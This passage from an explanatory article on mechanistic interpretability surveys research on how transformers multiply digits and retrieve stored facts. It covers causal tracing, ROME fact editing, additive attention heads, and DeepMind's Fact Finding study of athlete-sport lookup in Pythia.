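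Bai and colleagues partly traced how the network does this. At each position, first-layer heads attend to one digit from each number and write the result to the residual stream. When the network outputs c₂, second-layer heads attend to the earlier positions that hold the pairs a₂ and b₀, a₁ and b₁, and a₀ and b₂, along with the pairs needed for the carry. A head that attends to two digits with fixed attention weights can only add their vectors, so it stores something closer to the pair than to the product. They don't show in detail how the MLP layers turn pairs into products.

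The network also represents digits with waves of periods 10, 5 and 2, which fit its final activations with an R² of 0.99. Some of this fit is expected, because six functions would explain about 56% of the variance in ten arbitrary values.

To test their diagnosis, Bai and colleagues trained a new network without written intermediate steps but with the extra task of predicting t_k at each digit. It reached 99% accuracy, so a two-layer transformer can represent a solution, but ordinary training fails to find it. They attribute this failure to long-range dependencies, the dependence of a middle digit on many distant parts of the input.

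Wei objects that these long-range dependencies come from writing the numbers in a row (*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, 2026). Wei placed all the products a_i · b_j of the digits of two binary numbers in a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. The products move diagonally into one column, where carries pass from cell to cell. The network trained on numbers of up to 6 binary digits and made no mistakes in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 digits. A transformer given the same grid learned the single steps perfectly but failed when it had to repeat them.

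However, Wei's network is given the products in its grid, is trained on the correct result of every step, and can take more steps for longer numbers. A transformer, by contrast, has a fixed number of layers for each token it produces. Wei's result therefore suggests that multiplication is easy for a system with enough steps and somewhere to store intermediate results, which doesn't contradict what Bai and colleagues found.

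When a language model writes out its working, each token adds another run through the layers and stays available to read. A tool such as a Python interpreter can do the calculation instead, and Bai and colleagues note that some recent commercial models that multiply long numbers may use one. With written working and tools, current models do far more mathematics than any model described here can do unaided, but their correct answers don't show what happens inside a single run through the layers.

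## How a language model retrieves a fact

A model can't derive the Colosseum's country from a rule, so it has to recall it from training. Researchers usually split such a fact into a subject, a relation and an attribute. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", the subject is the Colosseum, the relation is "is in the country of", and the attribute is Italy.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, proposed a three-step account that much later work builds on. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 facts that the model got right.

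1. Early MLP layers add information about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token. This is called enrichment.
2. Attention heads copy information about the relation to the last position of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the last position read the enriched subject vector and extract the attribute that fits the relation.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at the end of "Colosseum" is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the country or the century. The first step therefore has to gather information that could answer many possible questions, and the third has to select the piece that answers this one.

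### Evidence for the three steps

To find when information reaches the last position, Geva and colleagues blocked that position from attending to chosen words. They blocked several neighbouring layers at a time because information could otherwise pass through the next layer. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. So the last position receives the relation before the subject, regardless of which comes first in the sentence.

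To measure enrichment, the researchers applied the logit lens to the subject's last token and checked how many of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Nearly half did in the later layers, compared with 4% for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL. Setting ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at the subject's last token reduced the share of matching words by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers in the same way reduced it by less than 30%.

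This measure counts loose associations as well as facts. The top words for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The experiment shows that early MLP layers add information related to the subject to the vector, but it doesn't show that the model could state each item as a fact.

To study extraction, Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to what each layer added at the last position. In 68% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the top word from at least one attention layer was the model's final answer, compared with 31% for MLP layers. The answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject vector, so the attention layers were selecting it and not just passing on the vector's top-ranked word. When they gave the attention layers an early, unenriched version of the subject vector, extraction fell by up to half.

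The account doesn't cover about a third of the prompts, in which no attention layer ranked the answer first. It also places some of the knowledge in attention heads, rather than all of it in the MLP layers. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, some attention head's weights alone mapped one of the subject's tokens to the attribute.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

An earlier paper, by Geva and other colleagues in 2021, suggests how an MLP layer could store facts. Each neuron has input weights that act as a key and an output vector that acts as a value. When the residual stream matches the key, the neuron adds its value to the stream. Dai and colleagues then searched for "knowledge neurons", neurons that express a particular fact, by estimating how strongly each neuron influences the answer.

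The pairs don't have to correspond to single neurons. Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, explain how one matrix can store many keys k₁, k₂, … with their values v₁, v₂, …:

M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying M by k₁ gives v₁(k₁ · k₁) + v₂(k₂ · k₁) + …. If the keys all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the result is exactly v₁. If the keys for the Colosseum and the Louvre overlap slightly, with k₂ · k₁ = 0.1, looking up the Colosseum returns the vector for Italy plus a tenth of the vector for France. A matrix can therefore store more pairs than it has dimensions, with small errors, much as superposition lets a model represent more features than it has dimensions.

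Whether this makes an MLP layer a memory depends partly on how we describe it. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, contrasts recalling a feature, where "Michael Jordan" triggers a stored link to "basketball", with combining features, where "Michael" and "Jordan" together activate "Michael Jordan". The same matrix multiplication can be described either way. To separate the two, Beckmann suggests dividing the largest absolute weight into an output feature by the sum of all the absolute weights into it. A ratio near 1 would indicate recall and a ratio near 0 would indicate combination, but this remains a proposal to test on trained models.

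### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a model recalls a fact with a form of activation patching called causal tracing. It takes three runs. The first is a normal run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", during which the researchers save all the activations. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so the model usually no longer answers "Seattle". In the third, they keep the noise but restore one saved vector. The effect of that vector is

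P(Seattle, with noise and the restored vector) − P(Seattle, with noise).

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts at the end of the subject's name, and conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact.

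They tested this by rewriting facts in a single MLP layer, with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the layer's output matrix W as a memory of the kind above. The key k\* is the pattern of neuron activity at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 short texts that end with the subject. The value v\* is an output vector that makes the model give the new answer, which the researchers find by optimisation. The edited matrix is

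Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where
Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves v\*, so the edited layer produces the new value for this subject. For another subject with key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small if the keys have little in common. The matrix C records how neuron activities vary together in Wikipedia text, and using its inverse makes the edit depend less on patterns that many other keys share. The added matrix has rank one because all its rows are multiples of a single vector.

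Meng and colleagues tested their edit on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After the edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in nearly every case, and in 96% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects, the true answer was still more probable 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered that figure to 40%. Editing knowledge neurons barely worked, raising the share of cases where the false answer was more probable from 22% to 29%.

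The edited model also used the new fact in free text, writing that Curie had worked with a fellow physician, Joseph Lister, and had invented the first vaccine. But the edits work in only one direction. Editing the Space Needle's location to Paris changes what the model writes after "Space Needle", but not which landmark it names for Seattle.

MLP layers may not play the central role in recalling facts in every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that role in GPT-type models, but finds that Qwen models rely more on attention.

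### Editing in the wrong place

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found almost no relation between where causal tracing locates a fact and where editing it works best, though the two should match if tracing finds where the model stores the fact. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they ran causal tracing and then applied ROME at nine different layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for the facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers the correlation was about zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

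These two percentages exaggerate the point somewhat. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the finding also held for reworded prompts and other ways of editing. Across four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

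Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where the vectors carry a fact, but they say that finding where a change would override it is a separate question. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a large addition at one layer can outweigh what several others add.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how an edit could work even in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact. An MLP layer has many more neurons than outputs, so most directions in its neuron activity have no effect on what it adds to the residual stream. Activity along some of these disconnected directions still differs between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Other directions could change the answer, but activity along them is normally the same for both. An intervention that mixes the two kinds can detect the subject through the first and change the answer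 through the second, creating a pathway that the model did not use before. They found such interventions for facts, although copying the layer's entire activity from one prompt to the other had almost no effect. They also showed that ROME edits in many middle layers of GPT-2 XL closely resemble these interventions.

A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for truthfulness. It found that optimised edits to 16 random attention heads often steered a model as well as edits to heads chosen for the purpose.

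Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reply that location matters if the aim is to remove the old fact and not just change the answer. They taught three models false sports for 16 or 64 athletes, fine-tuning only selected components. In one case they used causal tracing to select the components. In another they selected the MLP layers where a probe's accuracy at reading the athlete's sport rose sharply. These lookup layers do the enrichment, and only edits to them carried over well to multiple-choice questions. They then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes. After edits guided by tracing, up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information about the other half came back, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

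This result is compatible with that of Hase and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues agree that tracing is a poor guide to editing. For the athletes, Guo's group located a stage that the facts share rather than a separate place for each fact. The advantage also nearly disappeared when they changed the sport of all basketball players, or all players of another sport, at once.

### Adding up weak contributions

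In the three-step account, the heads extract the attribute that the relation specifies. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found a less selective process in Pythia-2.8B. They measured how much each component at the last position adds directly to the logits of possible answers. They also split each head's contribution into the part that comes from the subject and the part that comes from the relation.

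They found four kinds of contribution. Subject heads read the subject and raise its attributes, often regardless of the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for instance, one head still raises "basketball". Relation heads read "country of" and raise many countries, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the last position also raise many countries without favouring the right one. With made-up numbers, the logits for the Colosseum prompt might add up like this:

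| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MLP layers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **6** | **3** | **3** |

Italy scores highest because it is both a country and connected with the Colosseum. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to a test for divisibility by 6 that gives a number one point if it is even and another if it is divisible by 3, then subtracts 1.5. Only multiples of 6 end up above zero. The heuristic neurons that do arithmetic in Llama3-8B combine in much the same way.

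The additive account explains why wrong but related words, such as other countries or other facts about the subject, rank high among the model's predictions. It doesn't rule out selective extraction, because the relation can still affect how strongly a subject head attends to the subject. The evidence comes from a small, handwritten set of facts, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten predictions. Their preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

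Chughtai and colleagues suggest that their circuit partly explains the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Training on "A is B" strengthens the enrichment of A and the heads that read B from it, but neither helps the model get from B to A. This explanation also fits ROME's edits, which work in only one direction.

### Reading a relation with one matrix

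If the enriched subject vector already contains the attribute, reading it out might be simple. Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried to replace everything between the subject vector s and the final vector o with

o ≈ Ws + b,

using one matrix W and one vector b for each relation. The same pair should turn Miles Davis into "trumpet" and John Coltrane into "saxophone". The researchers did not train W. They calculated how the model's final vector responds to small changes in s for a few example subjects and averaged the results. For a single example s₀ with final vector o₀, b is o₀ − Ws₀, which makes the formula exact at that example.

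They then counted how often the formula gave the same answer as GPT-J. It did very well for some relations, such as the gender associated with an occupation, and poorly for others, such as the task a tool does. For the CEO of a company, none of the linear methods they compared matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. This is probably because each company has its own answer, so a few examples help with other companies only if each company's vector already contains its CEO's name in a common format.

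*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) finds similar differences between relations in four newer models. It also points out that a good fit can look better than it is when the model and the formula keep giving the same default answer.

Running the map backwards gives better evidence. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, the researchers added W⁻¹(o′ − o) to his vector, where o′ is the final vector for a guitarist such as Cat Stevens. Kowshik and Feucht recount that this worked slightly better than inserting Cat Stevens's own vector. So where the linear map fits, the model seems to read the subject vector in much the same way as the map does.

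### Two-step questions and unknown names

Some questions require two facts. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also examined how the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore uses the state as an intermediate result, even though it never writes the state's name. The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas.

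The second fact is a problem for any account in which recall happens once, early, at the subject's last token. The model can look up the capital of Texas only after it has found Texas, so it needs more layers for the second lookup.

A model also has to handle names it has stored nothing about. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Haiku that are active by default when a user asks a question and lead it to decline to answer. Features for familiar names suppress these default features. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answers "basketball", but for the invented name Michael Batkin it replies that it doesn't know. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, Haiku answered that Batkin played chess.

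Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. Strengthening the feature for unknown names made a chat model refuse questions about familiar people, and strengthening the one for known names made it invent facts about unfamiliar people. The features for unknown names also made later heads attend less to the name, which would interfere with the extraction step. Recognising a name is thus partly separate from retrieving facts about it, and a model may invent an answer when it recognises the name but fails to retrieve the fact.

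### Several routes to the same fact

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examines the enrichment step layer by layer. It uses 2,000 prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B with 32 layers and Qwen3 8B with 36. One prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the models complete with "German".

To find the layer at which enrichment is complete, they froze Merkel's vectors after a given layer, so that every later layer received the same version, and took the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German". They then searched for a small set of earlier layers that is enough to complete the enrichment. Starting from the embeddings, they skipped as many layers as possible before the next one they kept, then repeated the search from that layer. The skipped layers received activations from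 the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it did not need Merkel's information in those layers. In the paper's illustration, jumping from the embeddings to layer 5 fails, but jumping to layer 4 and from there to layer 8 works.

The researchers call such a set of layers a path. When they searched again without requiring the path to end where enrichment is normally complete, they usually found a second, deeper path.

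| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer at which enrichment is complete | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average path length, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer at which the second path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Prompts for which parts of both paths form another working path | 35.4% | 32.8% |

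The results support the claim that recall is distributed, since most facts need several layers of processing and no single layer supplies the answer. The evidence that recall is non-contiguous is much weaker for Llama, where two thirds of the paths skip no layers. Llama generally seems to use nearly all of its first few layers.

The second paths show that deeper layers can compute the attribute when forced to, but Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses these layers for enrichment in a normal run. The location of the second path also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received an earlier version of Merkel's vector instead of Gates's, Llama's second path ended at layer 17.7 on average, though its length hardly changed. There may also be more working paths than the search found, because it tries only a few of the possible combinations of layers.

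The study keeps the general order of the three-step account but revises the idea that the model completes the subject vector before reading from it. Enrichment still finishes in the early to middle layers, and when the researchers overwrote the subject's vectors after that point with those of another person, the model failed in over 99% of cases. But when they supplied the finished vector to the later layers and replaced everything before it, Llama gave the right answer in only 55.5% of cases and Qwen in 44%. In about half of Llama's paths and 64% of Qwen's, at least one layer also had to pass information directly to later words. Extraction can therefore begin before enrichment ends. In about 15% of paths, this transfer was necessary as early as the first layer, where the researchers did not expect the model to have computed the attribute yet.

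The word order of the prompts may explain some of the difference from the earlier account. In most of the prompts the relation comes before the subject, so the vector at "Merkel" can already reflect that the question is about her mother tongue. This isn't possible when the subject comes first, as in "The Colosseum is in the country of". Hochman and colleagues found no strong effect of word order, but they had few subject-first prompts.

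Their results also suggest why editing works in unexpected places. If a fact has to pass through several stages, an edit can succeed by disrupting any of them, even one that doesn't store the fact. The paths identify which layers are needed to recall a fact, but they don't explain how the neurons in those layers turn a name into an attribute.

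## Why stored facts resist explanation neuron by neuron

In *Fact Finding*, published in December 2023, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain factual recall down to single neurons. They studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, looks up the sports of 1,500 athletes. They narrowed the lookup to five MLP layers, but after six or seven person-months they could not explain how those layers work. They then argued that there may be little to explain beyond a lookup table.

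### Isolating the lookup

The Google DeepMind team chose athletes because one part of a name is seldom enough to identify the sport. Many people are named Michael and many are named Jordan, so the model has to combine the two names before it can retrieve "basketball" for Michael Jordan. Each prompt gave Tiger Woods and golf as an example, then asked for another athlete's sport, which was always baseball, basketball or American football. The team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. This filter probably let in a few lucky guesses, since a model that picks one of three sports at random is right a third of the time.

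The researchers then simplified the model. An attention head in layer 16 reads the sport from the end of the athlete's name, so they multiplied its weights by the unembedding's weights for the three sports to get a probe that needed no training. Replacing everything from layer 16 on with this probe lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%. They also reduced the prompt to the athlete's name and removed the attention heads from layer 2 on (counting from 0). With enough MLP layers, accuracy was still 94%, and it was 85% when they stopped after layer 6.

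That left MLP layers 2 to 6, with about 50,000 neurons. For two-token names, the input to these layers could be simplified to the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. This reduced model gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes, so these five layers do most of the recall, but the rest of the model also contributes.

To recall an athlete's sport, a transformer needs some neurons that respond to the combination of first and last name, because it can't just add up a hint from each. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that is no reason to think someone called Michael Duncan does.

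### Neurons that recognise a name

A single neuron can detect a combination of first and last name. If one input is 1 for "Michael" and another is 1 for "Jordan", then ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1) is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for anyone who shares only half the name. (Pythia uses a smoother function called GELU, which behaves similarly.) If each athlete needed a separate neuron, the model would soon run out. The team therefore proposed that each neuron detects many names and each name activates many neurons. A neuron for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also be active for Tim Jordan, but such errors would average out because every neuron covers a different set of names.

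Google DeepMind called this idea single-step detokenization. It implies that each neuron takes the name directly as input and adds every fact the model has stored about the person, so one layer could in principle be enough. The team tested three consequences of this idea.

If the neurons all work in parallel, no MLP layer should need the output of another. The researchers cut the connection between each pair of layers by replacing what one passed to the other with its average. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut the connections from layer 2. This is only moderately strong evidence against the neurons working in parallel, because layer 2 might change every name in the same way, and later layers might depend on that change.

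Google DeepMind tested the further prediction that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person, and it mostly failed for Michael Jordan. The researchers took nine facts the model knew about him, including his college's state, his shirt number and his film *Space Jam*. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average, one neuron at a time, and measured the effect on each fact. For almost every pair of facts, the effects were nearly uncorrelated. The exception was the year he entered the NBA and the year he played at the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

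Finally, the neurons that supply the sport should be the ones that detect the combination. The team measured this with

excess = (Michael Jordan) − (other Jordans) − (other Michaels) + (everyone else),

where each term is a neuron's average activity for those names. A neuron that only adds up hints has an excess of zero. If the four averages are 5, 2, 1 and 0, the excess is 2, so the neuron responds to the full name more than its halves can explain. For the neurons that the layer-16 head reads directly, the researchers calculated how much of the excess arose in the neurons themselves and how much was already present in their inputs. The neurons themselves accounted for a median of only about 23% of the total effect. Earlier neurons must have done most of the combining. The researchers made many subjective choices in this measurement and don't want to rely on it heavily, but it agrees with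 the other two tests, and together they make the single-step account very unlikely.

### Scrambling a name before looking it up

The failure of the single-step account suggested that the layers produce an intermediate result between the name and the sport. The team next proposed that the early layers scramble each name into a vector almost at right angles to every other name's vector, and that later layers look up the sport from that vector. They called this proposal "hash and lookup", after the hash functions that scramble inputs in a similar way in computing.

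A neuron that adds a contribution from the first name to one from the surname has the same limitation as the addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If it is active for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also be active for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Scrambling would remove this limitation by giving the four full names unrelated vectors, so a neuron could respond to any selection of them.

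Two results rule out a clean division into a scrambling stage and a lookup stage. First, a probe tested on athletes left out of its training identified the sport about 50% of the time before layer 2, compared with 33% for guessing. Pure scrambling would have kept the probe at chance until the lookup began. Instead, its accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer 2, though a larger rise between layers 4 and 5 suggests some specialisation. Second, the MLP layers produced larger outputs for known names than for invented ones from the start, whereas scrambling should work equally well for both.

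Another test supported the proposal. If a layer only adds up its inputs, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan have the same sum as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The researchers measured how far each layer departs from this, on a scale where 0 means the sums are equal and 1 means the swapped names are no closer than arbitrary unknown names. Most layers scored 0.6 to 0.7, while layers with randomly shuffled weights scored 0.2 to 0.4, so training made the layers depart further from simple addition. But any layer that detects combinations of names would do this to some extent, so the result doesn't show that scrambling is a separate step.

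The team also found one neuron with an obvious role. Neuron 6,045 in layer 5 is more active for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen other athlete about 89% of the time. Replacing its activity with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies evidence of baseball from earlier layers. When the researchers removed the directions carrying that evidence from its input weights, it was still more active for the baseball player 83% of the time, so it does more than amplify. It was also active on unrelated text, such as the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links".

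To test whether this neuron looks up individual players, the team removed from each athlete's vector every component in the directions of the other 1,500 or so athletes' vectors. The neuron still did better than chance, at 60%. This is weak evidence of lookup. If every baseball player's vector is a shared "baseball" direction plus a lot of noise, removing the other players' vectors doesn't fully remove the shared direction, and the neuron could be responding to what is left.

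This left a weaker version of the proposal, in which the early layers mostly scramble names but also pass on some information about the sport. The evidence broadly fits this version, but the team could not think of an observation that would clearly refute it.

### The argument that only a table remains

Google DeepMind then asked whether this failure should have been expected. To answer this, they distinguish two kinds of feature. A general feature, which they call a macrofeature, applies to many examples and might help with new ones. For example, "the first name is George" is a general feature, though it isn't useful for predicting a sport. A single-example feature, or microfeature, such as "is Michael Jordan", applies to one example or a few closely related ones.

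1. In a pure memorisation task, known examples say nothing about new ones beyond how common each answer is.
2. The input therefore has no general features that help with the answer. If it had any, the network could use them to make better guesses about new examples, and the task would not be pure memorisation.
3. The network's intermediate states can still contain general features that don't help, such as the first name. The residual stream carries these along, but they don't explain how the network gets the answer.
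4. Whatever does determine the answer must therefore be a mixture of single-example features, and this mixture has no simpler description as a general feature.
5. A complete description of such a mixture has to give its value for every example, which makes it a lookup table.

For example, in a made-up network with two neurons, neuron A raises the score for basketball and neuron B raises the score for baseball, each by the amount of its activity.

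| Athlete | Neuron A | Neuron B | A − B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 3 | 2 | 1 | Basketball |
| Tim Duncan | 1 | 0 | 1 | Basketball |
| George Brett | 2 | 3 | −1 | Baseball |
| Aaron Judge | 0 | 1 | −1 | Baseball |

The network gets all four sports right, but neither neuron has a sensible label. Neuron A is most active for Jordan and Brett, who played different sports. We can describe it exactly as

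3 × (is Jordan) + 1 × (is Duncan) + 2 × (is Brett) + 0 × (is Judge),

but this is just its column in the table. The first helpful general feature to appear is A − B, and that is already the answer. Neuron A alone gives a noisy version of it, since its average is 2 for the basketball players and 1 for the baseball players. This may be why the probes on Pythia improved gradually. Each layer adds part of a sum that becomes reliable only towards the end.

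The neurons in the modular-addition network can also be written as tables, but a short formula describes most of them well. The argument is that neuron A has no such formula, because nothing about the names predicts the numbers in its column.

### What the argument leaves open

This argument is only about what the intermediate states mean, so it may still be possible to explain how the lookup is organised. A programmer can understand how a phone book is stored on a computer, and why a search returns the right entry, without any rule that connects names to numbers. The matrix memory discussed earlier is an explanation of this sort, and Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) describes whole MLPs that work on a similar principle.

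The team accepts this possibility and suggests, as an example, that the lookup might resemble bagging, which adds together many weak classifiers, each only slightly better than chance, to make a good one. In the example above, neither neuron alone can get more than three of the four sports right at any threshold, but their difference gets all four. Describing this network as a sum of many weak votes tells us something true about how it works that isn't in any cell of the table.

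The team's objections to this approach are practical. They know of no efficient way to search possible forms of organisation, and each time they refuted one, several similar ones remained that were harder to test. They also doubt that such an account would be very useful without meaningful intermediate states. These are reasonable grounds for stopping, but they don't show that the organisation is unexplainable.

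The argument also allows for a stored table that is easy to read. A network with one neuron per athlete would have no helpful general features either, yet anyone could read it. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that such a network would be very inefficient and that there is no particular reason to expect training to favor a readable solution. The difficulty in Pythia therefore comes from both the lack of a rule and the way the model packs its facts together. Experiments are needed to find out how trained networks pack facts.

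Small networks trained on random tables are a good way to study how facts are stored, because the researcher knows every fact and can be sure there is no rule behind them. The team trained networks with one or two MLP layers to assign random labels to pairs of whole numbers and found them no easier to interpret than Pythia. It didn't publish these experiments because the results were all negative, as it told a reader who asked about them in January 2024. It's therefore hard to judge how thorough the search was.

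A later experiment had a similar outcome. BorisTheBrave (2025), in *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, trained a small network on a random table of bits. The network learned the whole table, with the solution spread across all its neurons. It stored about 2 bits per parameter, while the best design BorisTheBrave could build by hand stored 1.58, so the trained network must be doing something the design doesn't capture.

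### Memorisation with rules of thumb

Recalling real facts is rarely pure memorisation. Adding "s" usually gives the right English plural, but a model has to memorise "children". The team calls this memorisation with rules of thumb. Researchers can look for the rule inside the model as a general feature, so the argument applies only to the exceptions.

Facts can also predict each other. Suppose that nothing else about a set of points predicts their colour or shape, but nearly all the blue ones are circles and nearly all the red ones are crosses. A network can then save space by storing colour and shape together. Facts about athletes are often related in this way, since anyone who plays for the Chicago Bulls plays basketball. A model could store the team and derive the sport from it, and "plays for the Bulls" would then be a meaningful intermediate state. The low correlations between the facts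 about Michael Jordan suggest that Pythia doesn't handle all his facts together, but this evidence covers only one athlete and changes to one neuron at a time.

The athletes' names also contain hints. Some surnames belong to one famous player, and a name's cultural origin may make some sports more likely. The probe that was right 50% of the time before layer 2 had only the two separate halves of each name to work with. The team knew about these hints but set them aside because they can't account for the model's accuracy. Hints that researchers could in principle describe may therefore explain roughly a third of the improvement from guessing to the reduced model's 86%, and the rest requires knowing who the person is.

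### Treating the lookup as a table

Nanda and colleagues advise other researchers to study what the early layers produce instead of how they compute facts. A transformer's embedding is already a table with one vector for each token, and nobody expects to find an algorithm inside it. The team suggests treating the early MLP layers as an extension of this table to names of several tokens. Given "Michael Jordan", these layers return a vector from which later parts of the model can extract his sport, his team and other facts. Researchers can then investigate how the vector represents each fact and how the model uses it.

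This simplification is sensible only if the early layers depend on little besides the name. For the athletes, removing the rest of the prompt made little difference. The team also checked ordinary text by comparing a token's residual stream given the full text with its residual stream given at most nine preceding tokens. In the earliest layers, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 but often below 0.95, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. It fell gradually over the first ten layers and was especially low for punctuation and words such as "and". A table of names is therefore a good approximation for the athletes, but it leaves out some of what the early layers do.

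A researcher who studies only the output vector may also miss facts, because they find only the ones they thought to look for, and it's hard to tell whether there are others without understanding the layers. The team's answer is to check how much of the model's performance on ordinary text the known facts can account for.

Better tools for finding features may not remove the need for this compromise. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many simpler features, were new at the time, and the team had not tried them. The researchers expected them to find features such as "first name is Michael", "plays basketball" and perhaps "is Michael Jordan". These would describe a layer's inputs and outputs. But if each feature is spread over many neurons, explaining how the weights turn the inputs into the outputs still requires accounting for every neuron in the layer.

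### Later work on the same problem

About a year later, Nanda called the results fairly negative and said the project had taken much longer than it should have. He still considered the work that isolated the five layers one of the studies of factual recall he trusted most, though he admitted to bias. He had seen little research that built on it, and he recommended other approaches, such as transcoders, the kind of readable copy used to build the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

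The first half of the finding has held up fairly well in other models. Guo and colleagues, who edited facts about athletes' sports, repeated the probing in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Accuracy rose sharply between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8, much as in Pythia. They also found attention heads after layer 2 that affected how the model represents the sport, but left them out of their analysis because the heads might serve other functions, such as joining the parts of a name. It is therefore uncertain whether MLP layers alone do the lookup in these models.

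Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tried to find facts in the weights instead of the neurons. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and searches for the few pieces that the model needs for a given text. They applied it to GPT-2-small on two sentences, which stated that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf, and found 96 active pieces. Two of these, in the first MLP layer, were specific to Bryant's name and one was specific to Woods's. Suppressing them in the original model made it much less likely to predict the correct sport and had little effect on unrelated examples. The probability of Bryant's sport fell most when they suppressed a piece for each half of his name.

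Christensen and Smith suggest they may have found where the model stores these facts. The evidence also fits a different reading, in which the pieces help the model recognise the name and later layers supply the sport. It's difficult to tell these readings apart with only two sentences. The method picks out a small part of the weights that matters for one fact, but doesn't yet explain how thousands of such facts share the same layer.

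One reader of the DeepMind study proposed retraining the five layers with a single athlete's sport changed, to see which weights moved. Nanda replied that this would not show whether retraining had changed the stored fact or added something elsewhere that cancels it. For the same reason, a successful edit is weak evidence of where a model stores a fact.

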